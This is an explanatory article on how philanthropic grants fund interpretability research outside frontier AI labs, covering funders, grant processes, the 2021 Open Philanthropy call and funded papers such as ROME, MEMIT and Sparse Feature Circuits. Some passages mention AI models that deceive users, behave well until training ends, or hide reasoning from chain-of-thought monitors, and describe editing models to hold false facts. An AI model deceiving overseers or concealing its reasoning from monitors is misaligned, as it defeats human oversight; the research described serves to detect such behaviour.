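# Philanthropic and public grant funding for interpretability research outside the frontier AI labs

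## What interpretability research costs and who can pay for it

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of a trained AI model by examining the computation inside it. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists largely of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Looking at these numbers does not reveal why the model gives one answer rather than another. *AI interpretability research at Harvard University*, Giving What We Can's note on one grant in this field, calls the most powerful systems mostly a "black box". The companies that train those systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs, and they paid for much of the early modern work on interpretability up to 2021. Researchers elsewhere, mainly in universities and small nonprofits, need outside funding.

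### Looking inside a model

Suppose a model receives the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and continues with "Paris". Each of the model's layers computes a long list of temporary numbers, called activations, for every word. The model uses the last of these to calculate a score for each possible next word, and "Paris" gets the highest score.

To find where the answer comes from, a researcher first runs a second sentence, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and saves its activations. She runs the Eiffel Tower sentence again, but overwrites the activations at one layer and one word with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Rome", she has found a place that carries the deciding information. If it still answers "Paris", she tries the next layer or word. A few hundred such swaps produce a map of the places that matter for this answer. She can do all this without a theory of what the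 activations mean, but she learns only where the information is and still has to work out how the model arrived at it.

Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that attempts this further step, tries to reverse engineer weights and activations into algorithms that people can understand. In this work, a feature is a property that the activations represent, such as the text being about a French landmark. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together perform one identifiable piece of the computation, such as retrieving the city a landmark is in.

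Features are hard to pick out because a single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as combinations of a few features, which people may then be able to name. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for AI safety research describes sparse autoencoders as the most widely studied way of finding features. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect whether they carry some piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it, which is one reason to also alter the activations, as in the Eiffel Tower case.

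### Time, computing and weights

The first expense is researchers' time. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, reports in its notice *Northeastern University* that one postdoctoral position in mechanistic interpretability cost $116,072 in September 2023. The position was in the laboratory of David Bau, a computer science professor. Open Philanthropy later recommended $1,095,017 over two years, or about $550,000 a year, for Bau's own research on interpreting language models. These sums are one funder's contributions and probably understate the full cost, since a university usually provides the building and much of a professor's salary.

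Computing is another cost. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text, more than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor can hold. A model with 400 billion weights fills ten such processors. Commercial services sell a model's text output, but a researcher who wants to swap activations needs control of the machine that runs the model, or a service built for the purpose. Training a sparse autoencoder adds the cost of running a large body of text through the model to collect its activations.

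A grant generally cannot buy access to a frontier model's weights. Frontier labs sell the use of their best models through an interface that accepts and returns text, while the weights and activations stay on the company's servers. Outside researchers cannot perform the Eiffel Tower experiment on such a model unless the lab gives them access. They therefore depend on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and examine, and their grants pay for the time and computing needed to study the models developers have chosen to release. A lab's own interpretability team can start with the newest model, and the lab already owns or rents the processors to run it.

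### The funders

Outside money means philanthropic or public grants to researchers who do not work at a frontier lab. It excludes venture investment, the labs' own budgets, and gifts in kind from AI companies. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offered up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

The largest source is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana (GiveWell 2017). It became an independent organisation in June 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained the new name as part of an effort to work with more donors, having directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures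 in 2024 and more than twice that by the date of the announcement. Many pages still list older grants under the old name, and Good Ventures also lists many of them, so a single award can appear under three names.

The other philanthropic sources are smaller. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mostly supports academic research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grant rounds since 2019, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, many of them to individuals. Its managers, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, reported paying out 327 grants worth $12.16 million over a period ending in April 2023. The average grant across all the fund's subjects was about $37,000, and the median response time was 29 days.

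Manifund, a platform started in 2023, gives individuals budgets to make grants at their own discretion, usually called regrants. Manifund told these regrantors that it could send money within days of a recommendation, and that Open Philanthropy probably already knew about any organisation that had raised $1 million or more. Government agencies, above all the US National Science Foundation, fund universities through competitive awards.

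None of these funders is likely to outbid the labs for people. Coefficient Giving admitted in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some of the people it was recruiting could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies, and that it would not match such pay. It was referring to grantmaking jobs, but the same companies hire interpretability researchers, so a postdoctoral post at $116,072 has to compete with jobs there.

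### From first contact to payment

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants begin when its staff approach a candidate. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes how an investigator identifies a promising person or organisation, holds a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator looks into the planned work, the obstacles the candidate expects, and what grants of different sizes would buy. An investigation typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the candidate's time, while complex or multi-year commitments usually need four to six months. Leadership then decides based on a longer write-up, often within two weeks. Investigators can skip the opening note for a renewal of similar size, and certain senior staff have small discretionary pools outside the standard approval process.

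The alternative is a request for proposals (RFP), in which a funder publicly describes the work it wants and invites applications. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for 300 words and expected to reply within two weeks. Those who passed that stage sent a full proposal, preferably within six weeks, and staff aimed to decide within about two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could cover computing and the use of commercial models, salaries for a project of six months to two years, the start-up costs of a new academic laboratory, or general support for an existing nonprofit. People who wanted to found a new organisation could also apply, but they had to meet a higher standard. Open Philanthropy changed its approval process for this call so that staff could move faster, and Coefficient Giving credited the call with helping to raise its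 technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Applicants approved by Coefficient Giving still have to wait for the money, because it generally recommends grants to a legally separate payer rather than paying them itself. The payer, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, carries out its own legal checks. Over 99.5 per cent of recommended grants have received funding, so the main effect of the checks is delay. In 2024 the median wait was 22 days for individuals and US nonprofits, 40 days for nonprofits abroad, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities abroad.

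In total, a US university group that took the full six weeks to write its proposal for the 2025 call could have waited about five and a half months between the first form and the payment. That is a long time in this field. Open Philanthropy itself thought that a different AI system might become the most capable several times during 2025, at intervals of weeks or months.

Universities normally add a charge to research grants for buildings and administration, called indirect costs or overhead. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits this charge to a non-negotiable 10 per cent of direct costs for universities, and usually to 15 per cent for other organisations. A university can therefore add at most $100,000 to a grant with $1 million in direct costs. Under the 2025 call, a university that waives overhead on donations could ask to receive the money as a gift.

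### After the award

The award document gives the date from which the grantee may spend the money, and usually a deadline for spending or committing it. Few grants require formal written reports. For most, the grant investigator asks for updates by telephone or through a form, commonly every six months. A grantee who wants to change the budget or the research significantly writes to the programme officer, and Coefficient Giving may then amend the grant documents. Requests for more time should arrive at least a month before the end date. The grantee must return unspent money from a restricted grant unless the funder agrees to an extension. Unspent general support, which an organisation may use for any of its work, does not have to be returned.

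The published amount can also change. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of £845,790 for ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for AI safety work, with the note "The grant amount was updated in May 2025", but doesn't give the earlier figure. Each renewal also involves a new investigation and a new award, so one continuous line of research can appear in the records as several grants.

### What counts as interpretability money

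Funders describe their grants in their own words and don't use a common code for interpretability. Manifund's Trace database combines records from many funders, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject tags, that these may be inaccurate, and that some totals are its best guesses. It is more reliable to count grants by the purpose the funder published, which gives three classes: named grants, mixed grants and general support.

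A named grant is one whose published purpose is interpretability research. The two Northeastern awards qualify, as does Good Ventures' September 2024 award of $737,000, *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, for research, open course materials and a mentoring programme. Some of that money paid for teaching, but the teaching served the same purpose, and the funder titled the whole grant "Interpretability Work".

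A mixed grant lists interpretability among other purposes. Good Ventures' *Harvard University* describes a mixed grant of $1,000,000 over two years, from January 2024, for research on "interpretability, controllability, and safety" under Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. The two professors planned to study how far language models form internal models of the user and of themselves. All of that sounds like interpretability work, but the grant is counted as mixed because any division of the money among the three purposes would be guesswork. They also received a named grant, $110,000 from the Longtermism Fund specifically to develop their interpretability work, as Giving What We Can reported.

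General support grants do not reserve a fixed share for interpretability. Open Philanthropy recommended four such grants, totalling $9,420,000, to Redwood Research, then a new AI safety nonprofit, and described Redwood's work as AI alignment research without mentioning interpretability. Good Ventures lists two general support grants to Redwood totalling $8,790,000. Its list may omit part of the money, but neither funder explains the $630,000 difference.

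Only named grants belong in a total for interpretability. Mixed grants form a separate figure at their full amount, which is the most they could have added to that total, and general support is in neither figure. The four named grants above come to $2,058,089 and the one mixed grant to $1,000,000, while the general support for Redwood alone is about three times as much as all five together. Counting every dollar given to organisations that employ interpretability researchers would make the field look far larger, but ignoring general support altogether would miss money that may have paid for a good deal of the work.

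Some awards fit none of the classes. For example, Redwood received $1,100,000 through the technical safety call in 2025. Good Ventures describes the award as support for collaborations with external researchers. That purpose is too restricted to be general support, but the description names no research area, and the call covered 21 of them, only seven under model transparency. The award is therefore left out of the count. Money that passes through two funders, such as a foundation and then a regranting platform, is counted once, when it reaches the researchers.

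Even a careful count will miss some grants. Bergal and colleagues disclosed that the Long-Term Future Fund left 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, out of its public report at their request. Coefficient Giving commits in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* to publishing the vast majority of its grants, typically within a few months, though some entries combine several similar awards. From 2012 until mid-2025 it also wrote a short public summary of most grants. For later awards, readers may have little more than a title, so some interpretability grants may not be counted as such.

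## Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for interpretability proposals

In August 2021 Open Philanthropy circulated a draft public call for research on AI alignment, the problem of creating AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. The call covered four subjects, including interpretability. Open Philanthropy described it as an experiment and did not yet know whether it would run more. The resulting awards, made in April 2022, total $16.6 million in the current published record.

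### From draft to final call

Open Philanthropy's draft *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $750,000 for projects of up to two years, with a deadline of 1 December. Staff posted it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, and asked for comments. They had full descriptions of only two of the four subjects by then, and interpretability had just one paragraph and a placeholder for a link.

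The final version followed in October. Open Philanthropy now offered up to $1 million over two years and moved the deadline to 10 January 2022. Anyone could apply, whether they worked at a university, in a company or alone. Applicants could ask for more than $1 million, but they had to explain why they could not make the project smaller.

Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the call, worried that training an advanced AI system could go wrong in two ways. The first was that people might be unable to judge complex behaviour well enough to reward the right things. The second was that a system might receive plenty of good feedback, behave well throughout training, and still pursue the wrong objective in situations it hadn't met in training. Research on "techniques for enhancing human feedback" and on "truthful and honest AI" would mainly help people judge behaviour, while "measuring and forecasting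 risks" would track how both problems develop as systems improve. They hoped interpretability would let researchers find a wrong objective inside the network before it affected the system's behaviour.

An application consisted of a CV, a budget, an estimated duration and a project description of at most ten pages. Applicants had to explain the steps of the project, the result they hoped for, and how that result would make dangerous AI less likely. The draft form capped university overhead at the usual 10 per cent and encouraged larger computing budgets than academic grants usually contain. Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models. Staff planned to decide by late March, about eleven weeks after the deadline.

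Open Philanthropy set stricter reporting rules than usual. Recipients had to submit a three-page report every six months and a final report. They could not renew the grant, but staff might invite those who did outstanding work to apply for a larger and longer one.

### Olah's research agenda

Chris Olah wrote the interpretability part of the call, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted as *Interpretability* on 29 October. Olah was already working at Anthropic, a frontier lab in its first year, so a frontier lab employee defined what this outside money would support. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) lists him in its acknowledgements as a member of Anthropic's interpretability team.

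Olah divided the safety failures of a neural network into known and unknown problems. Developers can test for a known problem and correct it with human feedback, but they cannot test for one nobody has thought of. A model might also behave well on purpose until it recognises that training is over. Testing ordinary software also catches only some faults, and programmers find others by reading the code and reasoning about it. Olah compared a network's weights to the low-level instructions of a complicated program. If researchers could translate the weights back into understandable algorithms, auditors could review a network in much the same way.

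He had some evidence that this could reveal something unexpected. Researchers who examined CLIP, a model that links images with text, had found neurons related to race, religion, mental health, pregnancy and other personal characteristics. A neuron for Asian culture, for example, raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Most research on bias looked at a few categories such as race and gender, and would probably have missed some of these.

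Projects had to meet six conditions. They should translate a network's parameters into algorithms that people can understand, and Olah preferred a rigorous account of one small part to a looser account of the whole. The methods should work on standard, widely used networks and be able to discover unexpected algorithms without assuming what the network computes. They should also offer a plausible path to a complete explanation, and the effort they require should not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

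The condition about unexpected algorithms is hard to meet. For example, a researcher who trains a probe to test whether a model represents a noun's grammatical number will learn only about grammatical number. Even so, Olah listed some specific questions that were of particular interest for safety, including whether a model is deliberately deceiving its users, what controls whether its statements are true, and how large language models store factual knowledge.

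The long-range goal was to understand one modern network completely. Olah proposed three possible standards for this:

- **Every neuron.** Researchers have a theory of what each neuron detects. They then show, layer by layer, that if the theories for one layer are right, the weights produce what the theories for the next layer predict.
- **Every weight.** Researchers can explain why each weight has the value it has. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, one neuron detects wheels and another detects cars. The weights from the wheel neuron to the car neuron should be positive at the bottom and nowhere else, because cars have their wheels at the bottom.
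- **Reconstruction.** Researchers can write the weights by hand, from the theory alone, and obtain a network that does the same thing.

Researchers had roughly met all three standards for the circuits that detect curves in images, but nobody had met them for a complete network of any interest. InceptionV1 came closest, with about 30 per cent of its neurons explained. The curve circuit, with about 50,000 parameters, was the largest anyone had reverse engineered. GPT-J, an open-weight language model that Open Philanthropy suggested to applicants, has 6 billion parameters, about 120,000 times as many.

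Olah saw three directions for the work. The least risky was to find more features and circuits, because a newcomer could reliably find new ones. The same features often appear in many different networks, so each discovery would make later models easier to study. This practice also protects researchers from the common mistake of producing a plausible description that matches nothing the network does.

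Scaling circuits to larger models was harder. Olah suggested looking for structure that simplifies the work. For example, many early neurons in an image network are rotated copies of one another, so understanding one is enough to understand the rest. Such symmetries can simplify circuits in early vision by a factor of up to 50. The same reduction in GPT-J would still leave the equivalent of 120 million parameters, 2,400 times the size of the curve circuit, so language models would need other simplifications. Another possibility was that only a small part of a model matters for safety. Olah imagined a group of social reasoning neurons, making up 0.1 per cent of the model, where any attempt to mislead people would show up.

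The remaining direction was polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. An auditor who found a "female" neuron exciting a "nurse" neuron and inhibiting a "doctor" neuron would probably conclude that the model is biased. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, it is hard to tell what the connection is for. One theory was that models need more features than they have neurons, so they store them in overlapping combinations of neurons, which is called superposition. Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" such a network into a version without the overlap. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt at something similar.

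Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in proposals on scaling. But Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had not worked on interpretability, commented under Bergal and Beckstead's post that he was especially excited about work on small parts of models, without worrying too much about scale.

### The awards of April 2022

Open Philanthropy published the awards as a single entry, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), and has since changed both the total and the names. The latest version, which Good Ventures lists under the same title, has 24 recipients, six of them under interpretability. David Bau at Northeastern, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Ruth Fong at Princeton are in the United States, Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto and Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia University are in Canada, and Yonatan Belinkov is at the Technion in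 Israel. Of the others, eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, two on measuring risks and one on another subject. Nearly all 24 were at universities, although anyone could apply.

| Version | Published total | Recipients listed | Under interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | 24 | 6 |
| Updated March 2024 | $15,700,072 | 23 | 5 |
| Updated May 2025 | $16,604,737 | 24 | 6 |

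The total rose by $2,145,735, or 15 per cent. The 2022 version of the list included four people without an institution, two of them under interpretability. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had removed all four and added three professors, including Ganguli. Belinkov was the only name added between March 2024 and May 2025. Open Philanthropy does not explain the removals. It may have decided not to name private individuals, since cancelled grants would normally have lowered the total.

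The last increase, $904,665, may not be the amount of Belinkov's grant. Belinkov and his co-authors were acknowledging an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy as early as October 2022, and some of the increase may have gone to people already on the list.

Open Philanthropy gives no amounts for individual recipients or for the four directions, so the share that went to interpretability can only be estimated. If all 24 recipients received the same amount, each got about $692,000, and the six under interpretability got about $4.2 million together. If none of the six received more than the default limit of $1 million, they got at most $6 million. The limit does not imply a minimum for the six, because the other 18 recipients could have received the entire total without any of them exceeding $1 million.

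Both estimates assume that the list is complete, but Open Philanthropy writes only that the recipients "include" these people. If the total still contains grants to the four people Open Philanthropy removed from the list, there were at least 28 recipients, eight of them under interpretability. The equal-share estimate would then be about $4.7 million and the upper limit $8 million.

The award therefore counts as a mixed grant at its full $16,604,737, more than five times the $3.06 million in named and mixed grants counted so far.

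### Locating and editing facts

Bau and Belinkov worked with two colleagues at MIT on one of Olah's questions, how language models store factual knowledge. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a factual statement, such as "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", and saved all its activations. They then ran the same text with random noise added to the name, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations at one layer and one word, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

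Across 1,000 facts, the activations mattered most in two places. One, as expected, was at the very end of the text, just before the answer. The other, a new finding, was in the middle layers at the last word of the subject's name. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, rather than from attention, which moves information between words. Meng and colleagues proposed that these feed-forward layers work like a lookup table, taking in the subject and returning what the model has memorised about it.

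To test the idea, they tried to change a single fact by changing a single matrix of weights, W. Let k be the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", and v an output vector that leads the model to answer "Rome". They calculated k from sample texts and searched for v by optimisation. The new matrix W′ must turn k into v and disturb the other stored facts as little as possible, which is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

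W′ = W + u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where u = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the input vectors that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as required. For any other input vector q, the output changes by u times kᵀC⁻¹q, a number that is small for most unrelated subjects.

They called the method ROME. After editing GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they asked the model how to get to the tower from Berlin, and its answer included a train to Rome. They also used 7,500 false facts to compare ROME with finetuning (further training on the new fact) in GPT-2 XL. Both methods made the false answer more likely than the true one almost every time. The change carried over to rephrased questions in 96 per cent of cases with ROME and 88 per cent with finetuning. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected,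 the true answer remained more likely in 75 per cent of cases after ROME and 40 per cent after finetuning, compared with 78 per cent before any edit.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its performance declines after a few dozen successive edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with MEMIT, a method that solves the least-squares problem for thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over six layers of GPT-J. In a test that inserted 10,000 false facts, the edits succeeded in 99 per cent of cases and carried over to rephrased questions in 89 per cent. The model kept the right answer on similar subjects in 74 per cent of cases, down from 84 per cent before editing. ROME scored about 50 per cent on all three measures at this scale. Finetuning matched MEMIT on the edited questions but left the model unable to write usable text.

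The 10,000 edits took about seven and a half hours, and the GPT-J experiments fitted on one 48-gigabyte graphics processor. A university laboratory could meet the computing needs of research like this.

Meng, Bau and colleagues posted the first version of the ROME paper in February 2022, two months before the awards, so the grant can hardly have paid for the original experiments. In the final version, they acknowledge the grant alongside funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the Israel Science Foundation. MEMIT appeared six months after the awards, which makes grant funding much more plausible, and its acknowledgements credit the Open Philanthropy grant with supporting the project as a whole.

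ROME and MEMIT do well on several of the call's points. They work on standard language models and concern a narrow claim, which the editing experiments test by intervention. They do less well at discovering unexpected algorithms, because Meng and colleagues decided beforehand to look for facts with a subject, a relation and an object, and to treat a layer as a linear memory. They did not study other kinds of knowledge, and even a simple fact has to be edited separately in each direction. Editing a model to give Apple a new chief executive does not change its answer about which company that person runs. Meng and colleagues also did not explain individual neurons or weights, which is probably part of why MEMIT could work on a model with 20 billion parameters when the largest explained circuit had 50,000 parameters.

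### Finding circuits at lower cost

Belinkov's later work was closer to Olah's approach. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), who also acknowledge the alignment grant, looked for a way to find circuits with less computation. They used GPT-2 small as their test model, which has 32,491 connections between its components. The model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". To find out whether a connection matters for this task, a researcher replaces its signal with the one from the other sentence and checks whether the answer shifts. This requires running the model again for every connection, and larger models have more connections and run more slowly.

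An existing shortcut, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of all the connections from three passes through the model. It multiplies the difference between the two signals by the slope of the loss, which measures how badly the model does the task. The estimate can go wrong where the loss is flat. For example, if the loss were the square of one signal, and that signal changed from 0 to 2, the loss would rise from 0 to 4. But the slope at 0 is 0, so the shortcut would rate the connection as unimportant.

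Hanna and colleagues instead calculated the slope at five points between the two inputs and used the average. In the invented example, the slopes are 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. Their average is 1.6, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives an estimate of 3.2, much closer to the true value of 4.

Hanna and colleagues judged the resulting circuits by faithfulness, meaning whether the model still does the task when every connection outside the circuit carries the signal from the wrong sentence. They aimed to keep at least 85 per cent of the model's performance with 1 to 2 per cent of its connections, or roughly 325 to 650. On six simple tasks, the new method's circuits were at least as faithful as those from the older shortcut, though testing every connection separately sometimes gave better circuits than either. They also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known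 circuit and still not be faithful. Earlier studies had often relied on such overlap as evidence that a method worked.

This responds directly to Olah's request for methods that scale, and the faithfulness test helps guard against descriptions that match nothing in the network. But researchers have to choose a task and write pairs of sentences before they can start, so they find circuits behind behaviours they already know about. They also learn which connections matter, but not what those connections compute. GPT-2 small was five years old by then, and the experiments don't show how well the method works on much larger models.

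*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), from Belinkov's group, still acknowledges an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy nearly three years after the awards, although projects under the call were to last at most two years. Belinkov may have received an extension or a later award. A later award would also explain why his name was added to the list so late.

These papers involve only two of the six interpretability recipients, and none tries to resolve polysemanticity. Researchers at Anthropic worked on that problem on a large scale. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes extracting millions of features from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its contributors include Olah and Monte MacDiarmid, whose name appears, slightly misspelled, in the first group of recipients on Open Philanthropy's 2022 list.

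## Grants to university groups and individual researchers

Seven months after the April 2022 awards, Open Philanthropy gave David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University another $562,128, this time without a public call for proposals. It later made several more direct grants for interpretability, mostly to professors. Researchers who needed a few months' living costs or a few thousand dollars for computing could seek grants from smaller funders, mainly the Long-Term Future Fund and the regrantors on Manifund.

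### Open Philanthropy's direct grants

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Northeastern University, David Bau | $562,128 | 2 years | Interpreting large language models |
| December 2022 | FAR.AI, with Alex Tamkin | $50,000 | – | Machine learning interpretability |
| March 2023 | FAR.AI, with Alex Tamkin | $100,000 | – | A more interpretable network architecture |
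| September 2023 | Northeastern University, Sam Marks | $116,072, later revised to $72,062 | – | Postdoctoral post in mechanistic interpretability |
| January 2024 | Harvard University, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas | $1,000,000 (mixed grant) | 2 years | Interpretability, controllability and safety |
| May 2024 | Northeastern University, David Bau | $1,095,017 | 2 years | Interpreting large language models |
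| September 2024 | Atticus Geiger's research group | $737,000 | 2 years | Research, course materials and mentoring |
| April 2025 | Stanford University, Christopher Potts | $743,500 | – | AI interpretability |
| – | Leap Labs | $230,000 | – | Methods that work on any kind of model |
| – | Neel Nanda | $70,000 | – | Interpretability research |

These awards total $3,659,707, excluding the mixed grant to Harvard and counting the postdoctoral post at its revised amount. The Longtermism Fund's $110,000 for the two Harvard professors brings the total for named grants to $3,769,707. Most of Open Philanthropy's part went to a few recipients, with 47 per cent going to Bau's laboratory and 40 per cent to Geiger and Potts.

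The Stanford award was a gift, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* (2026), a copy of the entry in the funder's database. Stanford may therefore have charged no overhead on it.

Most recipients studied existing networks. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, and Alex Tamkin, whom Open Philanthropy also supported through a fellowship, instead used the larger of their two grants to try to design an architecture easier to interpret than the transformer, which the leading language models use (Longterm Wiki, *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research*, 2026). The project would probably not have qualified under Chris Olah's part of the 2021 call, which was limited to methods for standard networks.

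Open Philanthropy based its $230,000 grant to Leap Labs mainly on the recommendation of one outside technical adviser (Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*), whereas a public call invites competing proposals.

A newer award is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving gave computer scientist Sarah Wiegreffe $270,000 to study chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers (University of Maryland, *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency*, 2026). Overseers can check this text for signs of cheating, but only as long as the model needs to write its reasoning down. Wiegreffe's team will give models increasingly difficult problems, measure how much written reasoning each one requires, and then hide more and more of that reasoning from the overseer to find the point at which monitoring fails. They will also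 look for reasoning that a model conceals in its word choice.

Most of this work concerns a model's output, but Wiegreffe also plans to switch off some internal pathways during training so that a model can solve complex tasks only by writing out its steps. At most, the $270,000 counts among the mixed grants.

Organisations now receive much larger sums that are not earmarked for interpretability. In September 2025, FAR.AI received three-year funding of $28,675,000 for its technical team, a fellowship programme and governance work (Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*). That is 191 times the total of its two interpretability grants. Some of it may well pay for interpretability, but the share has not been published.

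### Four awards to one laboratory

Bau's laboratory, for example, received a series of direct grants, starting with his share of the April 2022 awards. Open Philanthropy describes the November 2022 award as following its April support, so Bau was probably one of the recipients whom staff invited to apply again.

The November grant provided about $281,000 a year, and the May 2024 grant about $548,000 a year. If both terms began on their award dates, they overlapped by six months. Both grants are described only as supporting research on interpreting large language models. Bau could therefore adapt the research as the field changed, but readers can't tell from the descriptions alone which grant funded a given paper.

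The September 2023 award is easier to trace because it paid for one person. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* names Sam Marks as the postdoctoral researcher. Six months later, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presented a new way of finding circuits. Yonatan Belinkov, another recipient of the April 2022 awards, was a co-author.

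Earlier researchers had built circuits out of neurons or attention heads, which are often polysemantic. Marks and colleagues built them out of sparse autoencoder features instead. They took pairs of inputs that call for different answers, rewrote the model's activations as features, and estimated how strongly each feature pushed the model towards one answer. The circuit consists of the features with the largest effects and the connections between them. A researcher can then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

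They showed one use for such a circuit with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could do well by learning gender. The researchers went through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed to be about gender. The classifier then did better on biographies in which gender did not predict profession, although its training data had included no female professors.

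Researchers using the fact-editing method ROME or the circuit method of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov had to decide beforehand which behaviour to study. Marks and colleagues also used a clustering procedure to pick out behaviours from ordinary text, and produced thousands of circuits without choosing the subjects themselves. This comes closer to the methods Olah had asked for, which could discover unexpected algorithms. But the results depend on how well the sparse autoencoder has captured the model's features, and a person still has to decide what each feature means.

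The grant probably paid for much of this work, since Marks, the first author, was at Northeastern when the paper came out. Open Philanthropy later reduced the grant by $44,010, or 38 per cent. The reason is unclear, but the post may have ended early or cost less than expected.

By 2025, several recipients were visible in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out what remained to be solved. Its co-authors included Bau, Wattenberg, Geiger, Nanda and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, alongside researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence of the grants' effect, however, because Open Philanthropy tends to choose people who are already doing well. Bau, for example, had published ROME before he received any of these grants, and he now also leads a shared facility for inspecting large models, funded by the US National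 Science Foundation.

### Stipends from the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, from $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Many were stipends that covered a person's living costs for some months.

Marius Hobbhahn received a grant in July 2022. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* gives the amount as $30,103, or about $3,345 a month, for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside a doctorate in Tübingen. The fund's managers liked Hobbhahn's posts on the Alignment Forum and noted a scholarship from a selective German foundation. They had no institution to assess and no long publication record, so they were mostly betting on Hobbhahn. Hobbhahn published several papers with established researchers and then founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that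 tests AI models and initially also worked on interpretability. Apollo launched in May 2023, about a month after the grant period ended.

The managers who made this grant also ran the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, so they were describing their own success and probably chose one of their better results. The stipend was for AI safety in general and does not count as a named grant. Hobbhahn might have founded Apollo without it, but the $30,103 paid for nine months in which he could build a record and meet collaborators.

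Other stipends were explicitly for interpretability. Logan Smith received $40,000 in the third quarter of 2024 for six months of work on circuits made of sparse autoencoder features (Longterm Wiki's *6 month salary for further pursuing sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding* (2026)). That is about $6,700 a month, twice Hobbhahn's rate, though Hobbhahn was doing a doctorate at the same time.

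There is no official total for interpretability funding. When a reader of the Long-Term Future Fund report of April 2023 asked how the money was divided between subjects, a manager replied that no good breakdown existed yet. In the same discussion, one manager guessed that they wrote out an explicit cost-benefit estimate for only 5 to 20 per cent of grants. They often handled similar applications and could reuse their earlier reasoning, which saved time on grants of this size.

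### How a regrant works

Manifund began its regranting programme in 2023 with 14 regrantors, who each had between $50,000 and $400,000 to give away. Manifund announced at the start that an anonymous donor had provided $1.5 million of the money. Neel Nanda joined later and received $250,000 to distribute in 2024. He had been an independent researcher supported by Open Philanthropy and now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Like Olah in the 2021 call, he was a frontier lab employee deciding which outside research to fund.

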